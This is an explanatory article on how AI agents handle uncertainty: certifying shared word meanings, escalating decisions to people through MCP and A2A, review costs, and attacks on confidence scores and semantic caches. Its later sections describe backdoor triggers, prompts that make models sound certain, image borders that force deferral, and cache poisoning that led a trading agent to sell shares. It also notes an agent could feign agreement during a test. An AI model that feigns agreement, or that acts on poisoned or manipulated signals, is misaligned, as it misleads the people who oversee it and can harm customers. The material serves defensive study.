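The check beat guessing by a wide margin, but a further test with Claude Sonnet shows that the vocabulary of allowed values was not always the reason. With that list hidden, accuracy on flight requests stayed at 72%. The model could tell that a customer had named no airline without seeing a list of airlines. On general questions, accuracy fell from 51% to 35%, close to guessing. The list for these questions contained the possible readings of each one, so it probably revealed which were ambiguous. Somebody has to write such a list before an agent can use it. The simulated user in these tests always answered correctly.

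Agents that share no vocabulary could learn one by working together. *Vocabulary Alignment in Openly Specified Interactions* (Chocron and Schorlemmer, 2017) describes an English-speaking customer and an Italian-speaking waiter who both know how ordering drinks works. When the customer hears "tipo" after ordering a beer, the rules of the task allow only some meanings, such as a question about size. Over many tasks, the agent raises its confidence in the meanings that fit and lowers it for the rest. The method assumes that every word has exactly one counterpart, which is not true of "flexible".

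### Testing whether two agents use a word alike

Two agents may share the vocabulary's definition of "flexible" and still disagree about whether it covers a ticket with one free change. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, therefore test how agents apply a word. Both agents judge the same cases, here a set of tickets, and say whether the word applies, does not apply, or neither. A public record stores every judgement so that outsiders can check the result.

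The software counts the cases on which both agents gave a definite judgement (k) and the share of those on which they contradicted each other (p). Because a small sample can look good by luck, it then computes an upper limit on the true rate of contradiction:

u = [p + z²/2k + z √(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. The word passes if u is no higher than a chosen threshold and the agents gave definite judgements often enough. Suppose the threshold is 5% and both agents judge 100 tickets. If they contradict each other once, u is 4.4% and "flexible" passes, but a second contradiction raises u to 5.9% and it fails. Even with no contradictions, a word needs at least 52 cases to pass. For decisions that matter, the agents then use only words that have passed.

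Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated two agents with six colour words.

| Difference between the agents | Disagreement, all words | Disagreement, certified words | Words certified, of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Moderate | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| High | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

Disagreement fell by 72% when differences were moderate and by 96% when they were high. But in 95 of the 100 runs with high differences, no word passed, so the agents had no words left to use with each other. That result is a useful warning, but the task still doesn't get done.

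In a test with real models, the researchers trained two copies of a small Qwen model to moderate content by different standards. Only the words "benign" and "sensitive" passed certification, while "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" failed. Restricting the agents to the two certified words cut disagreement from 5.3% to 2.6%, but the test used only 50 new cases, so the lower rate probably reflects just one or two disagreements. The restriction also prevented the agents from using the four failed words, which are the ones a moderator needs most.

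Meanings can drift after certification, for example when a developer updates one of the models. In a simulation of such drift, disagreement on certified words rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Testing the words again on new cases removed the one that had drifted and brought the rate back to about 2%. To restore a removed word, the agent with fewer definite judgements would adopt the other's usage, and both would take the test again. Schoenegger and colleagues call this step a sketch. It worked in simulation, but frequent use is a poor reason to prefer a meaning. For example, the airline's contract determines what "flexible" means for its tickets, however often the travel program has used the word.

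The method has other limits:

- It certifies single words, so two agents can agree on "high" and on "risk" but disagree on "high-risk".
- A word can pass on one kind of case and fail on another. "Sensitive" has different uses in medicine and politics.
- It covers two agents at a time, so larger groups need many more tests.
- It assumes honest judgements. An agent could feign agreement during the test and use the word differently later.

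Schoenegger and colleagues think such deception is probably beyond current systems. But an agent that has one prompt during the test and another at work may use the word differently without planning to. The agents may also agree and still be wrong, if both apply the same wrong definition.

### Objections that the agent never reads

All these methods depend on an agent responding when someone points out a problem. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, studied how agents respond when nobody has arranged the exchange. They collected three weeks of posts from Moltbook, a public forum where AI agents write to each other, and compared five of its communities with similar Reddit communities from before chatbots were common. They used phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong" to find comments that challenged an earlier one.

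| | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that reply to another comment | 66.3% | 6.4% |
| Challenges that drew any reply | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| Challenges after which the challenged author returned | 40.9% | 1.2% |

Some of this gap comes from the method. Only 22% of the Moltbook comments matched by the phrases were real challenges, compared with 66% on Reddit. Correcting for this reduces the ratio between the reply rates from about 33 to about 11. A language model classified the author as having returned and properly addressed the challenge in 34.4% of a Reddit sample, but in only 4 of 1,005 exchanges on Moltbook.

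The few agents that returned often made real repairs, so the researchers tested whether the others had seen the challenges. They gave four models the same challenges and varied what the forum software showed each model. GPT-5.4 used repair language, such as "I meant" or "you're right", in 40.9% of its replies when it could read the challenge and 7.8% when it could not. When it was shown a comment of the same length on a related topic, but without a challenge, the rate was 7.3%. Seeing the challenge increased repair language in all four models, while a notification increased it in three and slightly reduced it in the fourth.

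This does not explain the whole gap, because a forum also differs from a test in which the model has to reply. But it points to a fault that a designer can fix. If the travel program sends its confirmation from an address that accepts no replies, the model will never receive the customer's "No, I meant Denver" and so cannot correct the mistake, however good it is at repair.

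## Escalation to a person

Repair works when the customer or the program can supply the missing information. If the airline's fare page lists a change fee of $75 and its booking system lists $200, neither the customer nor the program can determine which is right, so someone at the airline has to.

Asking the airline is an escalation. It differs from clarification and abstention in who holds the decision afterwards.

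| What the program does | Flight example | Who decides afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Asks "Boston or Denver?" | The program, using the answer |
| Escalation | Sends the two fees to a member of staff | The member of staff |
| Abstention | Changes nothing and tells the customer | Nobody, unless she takes it further |

An escalation can also go to the customer. The program can ask her for a fact ("Boston or Denver?") and still choose the flight itself, or it can ask her to make a decision ("The fee is $200. Shall I pay it?"). Either way, it can continue the task once she replies.

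### A hand-over step by step

For the conflicting fees, a safe hand-over has five steps:

1. The program stops before the first action it can't undo. It can search for flights and hold a seat, but it doesn't pay.
2. It saves its state, including what it has done, what it has read and the exact action it was about to take.
3. It sends the request to someone with the authority to decide.
4. It waits until a deadline. If nobody replies, it takes the safest available action, which here is to leave the booking alone and tell the customer.
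5. When a reply arrives, it checks that the approval covers the action it is about to take and that the seat and price are still the same. Then it acts once and records the result.

The request should let the reviewer decide without repeating the program's work:

```
Request:         move Friday flight to the morning (booking BOS417)
Proposed action: change to the 8:40 flight and pay the fee
Evidence:        fare page, last updated in March: $75
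                 booking system, read today: $200
Failed check:    the two fees should match
Done so far:     seat held until 18:00, nothing paid
Options:         pay $75 / pay $200 / waive the fee / change nothing
If no reply by 17:30: release the seat and change nothing
```

The last line matters because a person having a busy day will most likely not reply. A program that treats silence as approval will make its riskiest payments when nobody is checking them.

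### How protocols carry the pause

A person may take an hour to reply, and the software has to preserve the paused work until then. Caldeira (2026), in *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents*, reports that many systems used to keep a network connection open and hold the half-finished tool call in one server's memory. If that server restarted or the connection timed out, the work was lost.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) ends the connection instead. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* sets out the exchange:

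1. The agent's software calls a tool.
2. The tool's server replies that it needs more input. It sends its questions along with a string that records its state, and the call ends.
3. The agent's software collects the answers.
4. It makes the same call again, adding the answers and the unchanged string, and the server continues from there.

Since the string passes through other software, the server has to protect it against tampering wherever a change could do harm. The specification also recommends that the string expire soon and work only for the same user and the same request. These precautions don't stop someone from using an approval twice, so a server that charges a fee has to make sure it charges only once.

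Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines the form of these questions. The server can ask for text, numbers, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. The user can accept, decline or cancel, and the server has to handle all three. Cancelling includes closing the window, so it means the user has not decided. Software can fill in default values, but a designer should leave the approval field for a payment empty.

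For passwords and payment details, the server must send the user to a web page instead, so they never pass through the agent's software. Here "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page. A travel program that treated "accept" as proof of payment could confirm a change that nobody had paid for.

MCP sends the question to the user of the agent's software. If a staff member has to answer instead, the designer has to route the question to them.

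Caldeira built a demonstration in which an agent calls a tool to run a script that deletes old user records from a company's main database. The server identifies the script as destructive and returns a confirmation form. It also signs a record of the database, the script's name and the time. When the agent calls again, the server refuses to run the script if the record is more than five minutes old, has been altered or doesn't match the new call. Caldeira also advises limiting the number of rounds, so that a faulty tool can't keep requesting input forever.

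The demonstration only simulates the deletion, and it runs on one server, so it doesn't test whether a second server could take over. The signature covers the script's name but not its contents, so the record would still match if someone edited the script during the pause. For a flight change, the signed record should therefore include the flight and the fee as well as the booking number.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for agents that delegate work to other agents. Version 1.0 dates from March 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026). Each task has one of nine states, such as "working" or "completed", and two of the nine are for interruptions. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* illustrates one of these, "input-required", with a flight booking. A client asks for a flight, the agent switches the task to "input-required" and asks which cities to fly between, and the client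 replies using the same task number.

That example is a request for clarification. The specification provides the other interrupted state, "auth-required", for when a person must approve a destructive action. An agent that can't give the approval can put its own task into the same state and pass the request on. If the airline's agent needs approval for a $200 fee, it can send the request to the travel program, which can pass it to the customer.

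The approval may reach the airline's agent by another route, and the agent can then continue without waiting for a message from the travel program. The program may miss the change unless it keeps checking the task or subscribes to updates. The agent has to pause before it marks the task as completed, because a finished task can't restart, according to A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task*.

Agent Client Protocol (2026) made its own version of elicitation stable in July. A draft of AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, forbids software from reporting an interrupted run as a success. This rule would prevent one kind of silent error.

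### A proposed format for confidence and actions

These protocols can carry a question, but they don't require the agent to state how sure it was or what kind of doubt made it stop. *MARC* (c4tz, 2026) proposes a common format for reporting both. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can submit to the body that develops internet standards, and not an adopted standard. The May 2026 version expired on 4 November.

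At each decision, a program that follows MARC records:

- an estimate, made before it answers, of whether it can handle the request reliably
- the main source of doubt, which can be ambiguity, missing evidence, limited ability, conflicting evidence or a safety rule
- one of seven actions: answer, clarify, retrieve, use a tool, deliberate, abstain or escalate
- a separate confidence in the answer, if there is one.

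Safety, legal and policy rules come before any score. After that, the action depends on the source of doubt and what could remove it. When two fees conflict, MARC ranks a search, a tool or an escalation above a direct answer.

The record also has to show what its confidence level refers to. A program that escalates the fee dispute may have low confidence in its answer and high confidence that escalating is right. If the record listed only "high", a reviewer could take it as support for the $200 fee. Even with this label, one company's "high" may not match another's, since each sets its own thresholds. MARC also lets developers choose how to compute the numbers, so an overconfident program will record confidence levels that are too high.

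### Scores, fixed rules and the reviewers' time

A program can escalate when its score falls below a threshold, or before every action of a certain type, such as a payment or a deletion. The choice depends partly on how much reviewing the company can afford.

Suppose the travel company handles 10,000 cases a day, escalates 5% of them and needs four minutes for each review. The 500 reviews would take 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, which is more than four people can do in eight-hour shifts.

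Now suppose 1,000 of the cases involve a payment, and the program gets 40 of those wrong, along with 260 of the other 9,000. The table compares three triggers, using invented numbers.

| Trigger | Cases reviewed | Hours | Wrong payments reviewed | Other errors reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 500 | 33 | 25 of 40 | 160 of 260 |
| Any payment | 1,000 | 67 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 260 |
| Either | 1,400 | 93 | 40 of 40 | 160 of 260 |

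The score misses 15 wrong payments because the program was confident about them. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested often made confident errors too. A score also fails when the designer applies its threshold to new data without checking that the threshold still works, or when the reviewer knows no more than the program. Learning to defer is meant to address the problem with the reviewer.

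A fixed rule doesn't depend on the program's confidence score, so it still works when that score is badly wrong. But it catches only the actions on its list. A rule about payments would let through a free flight change, even though the change can lose the customer the last seat on her original flight. A rule against deleting records may not stop a command that overwrites them all with blanks. Rules also send reviewers many cases that need no review, such as the 960 correct payments out of 1,000 in this example.

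Using both triggers covers the agent's confident mistakes about payments, but the company must review 900 more payments than with the score alone. Those reviews take 60 hours and find 15 more errors, or four hours per error, which may be too much work for a $75 fee. If 12 of the 15 errors were among the 200 largest of these 900 payments, reviewing only those 200 would take just over an hour per error. A sensible default is therefore to use a fixed rule for actions that are expensive or impossible to undo, and a score for the rest.

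The total hours also leave out waiting time. If the 500 low-score cases arrive evenly over ten hours, that is 50 an hour. A reviewer can handle 15 an hour, so three reviewers fall behind by five cases every hour. Within the first hour, new requests wait more than five minutes, which is longer than approvals last in Caldeira's demonstration. By the end of the day, the wait is over an hour. Four reviewers would keep up on average, but the approval deadline would still have to allow for time in the queue, or the program will have to ask for approvals again.

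### How often agents stop in practice

The largest public study of escalation to a person is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and measures them in turns. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's study by the software company Cosmic. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on these tasks as on the simplest ones.

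Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping in 500,000 turns, and the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The table gives the most common ones.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
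| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

Only the stops for approval, 11% of the total, are clearly escalations. Stopping to offer a choice of approaches can also be an escalation if the user's choice settles the matter, but in many of the other stops the agent is only collecting information.

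The study doesn't show that Claude Code stopped at the right moments. An agent that asked at random, but more often on hard tasks, could produce the same rates. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect how often the agent asks. In nearly a third of interruptions, users supplied context or corrections, and the agent should perhaps have asked first in some of these cases. A better test would compare how often the work went wrong with and without a question, on tasks of similar difficulty.

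Anthropic also examined about a million tool calls that customers' agents made through its programming interface. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, so a fixed rule for such actions would have interrupted few calls. But an email to a customer counts as irreversible in the study, and a customer-service agent may send one in nearly every case. At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, appeared to cover 80% of the calls. People seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Claude made these judgements too, and it sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none, so the true shares of calls involving people are probably lower.

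Cursor, which makes AI coding software, has published figures for a mode in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions. When the classifier blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer alternative without involving the user. About 7% of chats had at least one interruption. Some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked, but that figure counts actions rather than chats, so the two aren't comparable. If a chat had 20 actions, each equally likely to cause an interruption, 7% of chats would correspond to about 0.4% of actions. Fewer interruptions are an improvement only if the classifier doesn't let more harmful actions through, which these figures don't measure.

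Both companies' figures on interruptions come from coding, where people can test the result before they use it. Customer service made up no more than a few percent of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. A travel company should therefore measure its own escalation rate before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

### How carefully people review requests

Escalation helps only if the reviewer reads the request. There is little direct evidence on how carefully people read an agent's requests when they get many. The closest evidence in Anthropic's study is how often people stop reviewing individual actions. By default, Claude Code asks for approval of each action, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%.

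Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that they still supervise the agent but now watch its work and step in when needed. It therefore argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action. The interruptions do suggest that many experienced users are paying attention. But these users may also have harder tasks, and people who found the agent unreliable may have left before reaching 750 sessions. The study doesn't measure how many mistakes people missed, either when approving each action or when watching and stepping in.

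Watching and interrupting also suits code, where a programmer can undo an edit, better than payments.

How the agent presents a request may also matter. As c4tz notes, a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations can make users overconfident. A long, fluent argument for the $200 fee could therefore make a reviewer more confident in the fee without making it more likely to be right. It is probably safer to show the two conflicting records first, as in the request above.

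Careless reviews also make escalation worthwhile less often. In the earlier cost example, reviewers got 1% of cases wrong and the program escalated when its confidence was below 0.79. If tired reviewers got 10% wrong, the average cost of an escalation would rise from 10.5 to 15, and the threshold would fall to 0.70. Sending reviewers more cases can make them careless. If the company started reviewing all 1,400 payments but kept its 33 hours of staff time, each payment would get less than a minute and a half instead of four minutes.

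The company can measure how often its reviewers miss errors by mixing in cases with known errors, set up so that approving one has no effect. If reviewers approve 6 of 40 such cases, they are missing about 15% of errors. At that rate, they would approve about 28 of the 185 errors that the low-score trigger sends them.

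## Attacks on confidence scores and thresholds

Once a confidence score decides whether a program pays, asks or calls a reviewer, people can gain by manipulating it. They often have the means, because the program computes the score partly from material that others supply, such as a customer's message, a web page or a scanned receipt. An attacker might try to:

- make a wrong answer look certain, so that no check stops it
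- make easy cases look doubtful, so that they flood an expensive model or the human reviewers
- make a harmful request resemble a common one, so that a cache gives other customers the wrong answer.

Tests on ordinary cases are a poor measure of how well a confidence score resists attack. If the score misses 1% of errors in normal use, an attacker can search for a request that causes one of those missed errors and send it repeatedly.

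In an early attack, described in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four open models so that a hidden trigger, such as a particular phrase, made them look unsure. On multiple-choice questions, the trigger spread the probability almost evenly over the options but kept the same top answer. Four options might go from 94%, 2%, 2% and 2% to 28%, 24%, 24% and 24%. The phrase raised uncertainty on 97% to 100% of test questions, though any rise counted as a success. In the model on which they tested defences, further training on clean data did not remove the trigger, and it still worked on 77% of questions after they deleted a fifth of the model's weights. This attacker has to alter the model before a company installs it, whereas the later attacks below change only the input.

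### Making a wrong answer look certain

An attacker can make some uncertainty scores less reliable by telling the model to sound sure. When Bakman and colleagues added a few sentences to the prompt telling the model to answer with conviction and avoid hesitation, many of the 19 scores they tested became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Typos and earlier chat messages made little difference. With GPT-4o-mini, scores based on token probabilities worsened most, while those based on agreement among samples worsened less.

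Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower stated confidence with small edits to the question, such as typos and synonyms. They did not try to raise it because the models were already so confident that there was little room. The edits often changed the answer without changing the confidence much. On medical exam questions, one kind of edit changed 32% of GPT-3.5's right answers, while its average confidence fell only from 93.7% to 92.3%. With GPT-4o, one kind of edit changed 13% of right answers and lowered average confidence by 5 points, and another changed 25% and lowered it by 7 points.

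Obadinma and Zhu also used a set of questions that other researchers had altered to cause errors without considering confidence. Accuracy fell, but confidence dropped by at most 5%. This is a weakness for an agent, because a threshold can catch the extra errors only if the score falls when they occur, though Obadinma and Zhu count it as robustness.

Token probabilities may do better against attacks that don't target the score. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) tested attacks that push a model towards a wrong factual answer. When the attacks succeeded, measures such as entropy and perplexity showed more uncertainty, which software could use as a warning. An attacker who knows about the warning could add instructions telling the model to sound sure. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that common scores are less reliable on unusual or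 adversarial questions. In tests with four models, the score it proposes had an AUROC 0.1 to 0.2 higher on average than the best alternative.

Checking agreement among samples is the better-supported defence, but it can require ten extra model calls per decision. Averaging several scores also improved error detection in Bakman and colleagues' study. Obadinma and Zhu reported that asking for the answer and the confidence in separate steps helped little.

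### Making easy cases look doubtful

A cascade sends a query to the large model when the small model's confidence is low, so a user who wants the large model's answers at the small model's price has a reason to lower that confidence. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forced Deferral* on cascades that answer multiple-choice questions about images. They added a border to each image, computed to lower the small model's confidence, and left the question unchanged. The same border worked on new images. The attacker needs access to the small model or a closely related one, but doesn't need to know which confidence score or threshold the cascade uses.

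The table shows average confidence on college-level questions for the two small models they attacked.

| Score | Gemma, normal → attacked | Qwen, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen answer | 0.87 → 0.04 | 0.73 → 0.09 |
| Average token probability | 0.86 → 0.49 | 0.80 → 0.59 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.55 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.24 |

Agreement among samples held up against the instruction to sound sure, but it did not protect against this attack. In most settings, nearly every attacked image went to the large model, even when the operator had set the threshold to send only a small share of images there.

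With the costs from the earlier cascade example, sending 10% of questions to the large model costs an average of 4 units per question. Sending all of them costs 22, more than the 20 for using the large model alone. Monitoring accuracy would not reveal the problem, because accuracy goes up. On about 2,000 science questions, the attack raised the Gemma cascade's accuracy from 75% to 87%.

Liu and colleagues tried to remove the pattern by compressing the image, adding noise or reducing the number of colours. Compression helped most, but none of the three restored normal routing. An attacker could probably get around a defence that cropped the edges, because a version of the attack that covered the whole image still raised accuracy from 74% to 86% in one test of 117 questions.

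Distracting words can also lower a model's stated confidence. Obadinma and Zhu added them to the developer's standing instructions, which cut Llama-3-8B's confidence by 10 points on average and by almost 30 in the worst of twelve settings. GPT-3.5's fell by less than 2 points on average. Outsiders can seldom edit those instructions, which limits the threat.

The defences tested on Llama against a more natural-sounding version of this attack did more harm than good. A filter for unnatural text let most of the attacks through, and neither paraphrasing the prompt nor making small random changes to it reliably restored the original confidence. Paraphrasing also changed the stated confidence on 34% to 92% of prompts that contained no attack, and random changes did so on 72% to 100%, so a threshold set on the original prompts might no longer fit.

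None of this work tested human reviewers, but they have less spare capacity than a data centre. The four reviewers who could just keep up with the travel company's 50 cases an hour would fall behind if an attacker added 11 doubtful requests an hour.

### Making a harmful request match a stored one

If customers share a semantic cache, which reuses stored answers for similar questions, an attacker can plant an answer that other customers will receive.

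Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, compare embeddings to hashes, the short codes that software computes from data. A secure hash changes completely when one letter of the text changes, which makes it hard to find two texts with the same code. But the cache works only if similar questions have similar embeddings, so an attacker can look for a request that means something else but has an embedding close to that of a common question.

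They also prove a lower bound on wrong matches for a stored answer:

share of reuses that are wrong ≥ 1 − (share of requests the answer suits) / (share of requests that reuse it)

If an answer suits 20% of requests and the cache reuses it for 50%, at least 60% of the reuses are wrong. This bound follows from counting and holds even when no one is attacking the cache, but it shows how a loose threshold gives attackers an opportunity.

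In the main test, the researchers planted entries aimed at 50 ordinary questions in a cache that accepted matches at a similarity of 0.8. Between 83% and 87% of the questions retrieved the planted entry. On caching services from Amazon and Microsoft, the share was 78% to 88%. The attack still worked 50% to 87% of the time when it was prepared on a different embedding model from the one the cache used.

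The researchers then attacked an agent whose cache stored tool calls and their results. The planted entry matched 91% of requests, and the share of tasks in which the agent used the right tool fell from 93% to 9%. That drop is about what one would expect if the agent worked normally on the other requests. In a case study, a customer of a trading agent asked about market news, and the cache returned a planted reply that led to the sale of 5,000 of the customer's shares.

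A separate cache for each customer stops attacks between customers. It also reduces reuse, a drawback that Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe but do not measure. They also tried adding a secret string to every request before computing its embedding, so that an attacker could not reproduce the embeddings exactly. This lowered the share of questions that retrieved the planted entry by at most 21 percentage points.

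### A filter for planted answers

Several of the same researchers helped develop a filter in September 2026. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, start from the observation that a planted request has two parts. One resembles the victim's question, and the other leads the model to the false answer. Deleting the second part should make the stored request more similar to the victim's question. The filter therefore tries many shortened versions of the stored request and computes

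deletion gain = highest similarity of any shortened version − similarity of the full request

Suppose an attacker has stored the question "What is the change fee on a basic fare?" with extra text that produced a false fee. A customer then asks what it costs to change a basic ticket. The full stored request has a similarity of 0.91 to her question, and removing the extra text raises it to 0.96, a gain of 0.05. Deleting words from a legitimate stored question usually lowers the similarity, so the gain is negative.

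Honest requests can also contain removable text, such as "please answer briefly". So the filter also checks whether the deleted text seems to have shaped the stored answer, for example because the answer repeats its words. The filter rejects a match only if both tests indicate an attack, and the model then generates a new answer. On honest requests with such phrases, the filter rejected 48% to 94% of matches when it used deletion gain alone, and 6% to 13% when it used both tests.

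The table compares defences against three kinds of attack, with about 800 planted entries each. The researchers set every defence to reject about 5% of honest matches.

| Defence | Blocked: computed suffix | Blocked: false answer appended | Blocked: fluent rewording | Added time per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter similarity threshold | 96% | 37% | 24% | None |
| Filter for unnatural text | 43% | 2% | 5% | 79 ms |
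| Secret string | 100% | 61% | 38% | None |
| Language model as judge | 100% | 70% | 72% | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion filter | 98% | 96% | 82% | 0.02 ms |

The earlier study used computed suffixes, and a stricter threshold alone blocks nearly all attacks of this kind. Its high success rates were probably due largely to the loose threshold of 0.8. Fluent attacks are harder to stop. Without a defence, 30% of the fluent rewordings and 80% of the appended answers gave a customer the false answer. The deletion filter cut these shares to 0.6% and 2.6%.

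The filter needs 11 to 104 kilobytes of storage per entry, and on real prompts it rejected 5% to 6% of valid matches. It removed 3.5% of all matches for web searches, 7.4% for classification prompts and 30.6% for chat prompts. At the threshold of 0.90, 84% of all chat matches were wrong according to the benchmark's labels. These figures imply that about 97% of the chat matches the filter removed were wrong, but so were about 78% of those it kept. The filter is designed to detect planted text, so it can't replace a well-chosen threshold.

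Attackers can also adapt to the filter. In the most demanding test, the attacker knew the victim's exact question and optimised against the filter directly. The attack's success rate fell from 58.7% without the filter to 8.7% with it, which is still too high for payments. The method also assumes that the model would have answered the plain question correctly, so it isn't designed to catch the model's own mistakes.

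### Independent signals, limits and fixed rules

Adding more scores helps only if an attacker can't change them all together. The image border lowered three scores at once because they came from the same small model. For the travel program, the airline's booking database is a better second signal because a customer's message can't alter it, although it doesn't show which trip the customer means.

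Requiring payments to pass several checks makes it harder for an attacker to get a wrong one through, but can make it easier to flood the reviewers. Suppose the attacker can manipulate each of two independent checks 20% of the time. If the program acts only when both checks pass, a wrong action gets through 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. But the attacker can make an easy case look doubtful by manipulating either check, which works 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the time.

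A cap on each customer's escalations, or on calls to the large model, limits how much one account can use. If the program acts on its own judgement once the cap is reached, an attacker can exhaust the cap with harmless requests before sending a fraudulent one, so it is safer to leave the booking unchanged. An attacker with many accounts could still delay everyone else, and an honest customer with several difficult requests would also reach the cap.

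A rule that every payment needs approval doesn't depend on the confidence score, so an attacker can't disable it by manipulating the score. But the code that carries out the payment has to enforce the rule. In the trading example, the cached reply bypassed the model, so a prompt instruction to ask before selling would have had no effect. The rule doesn't prevent flooding, since an attacker can still request many payments. A reviewer may also approve a bad payment if all the evidence on the screen came from the attacker, so the program should fetch the booking and the fee again before asking for approval.
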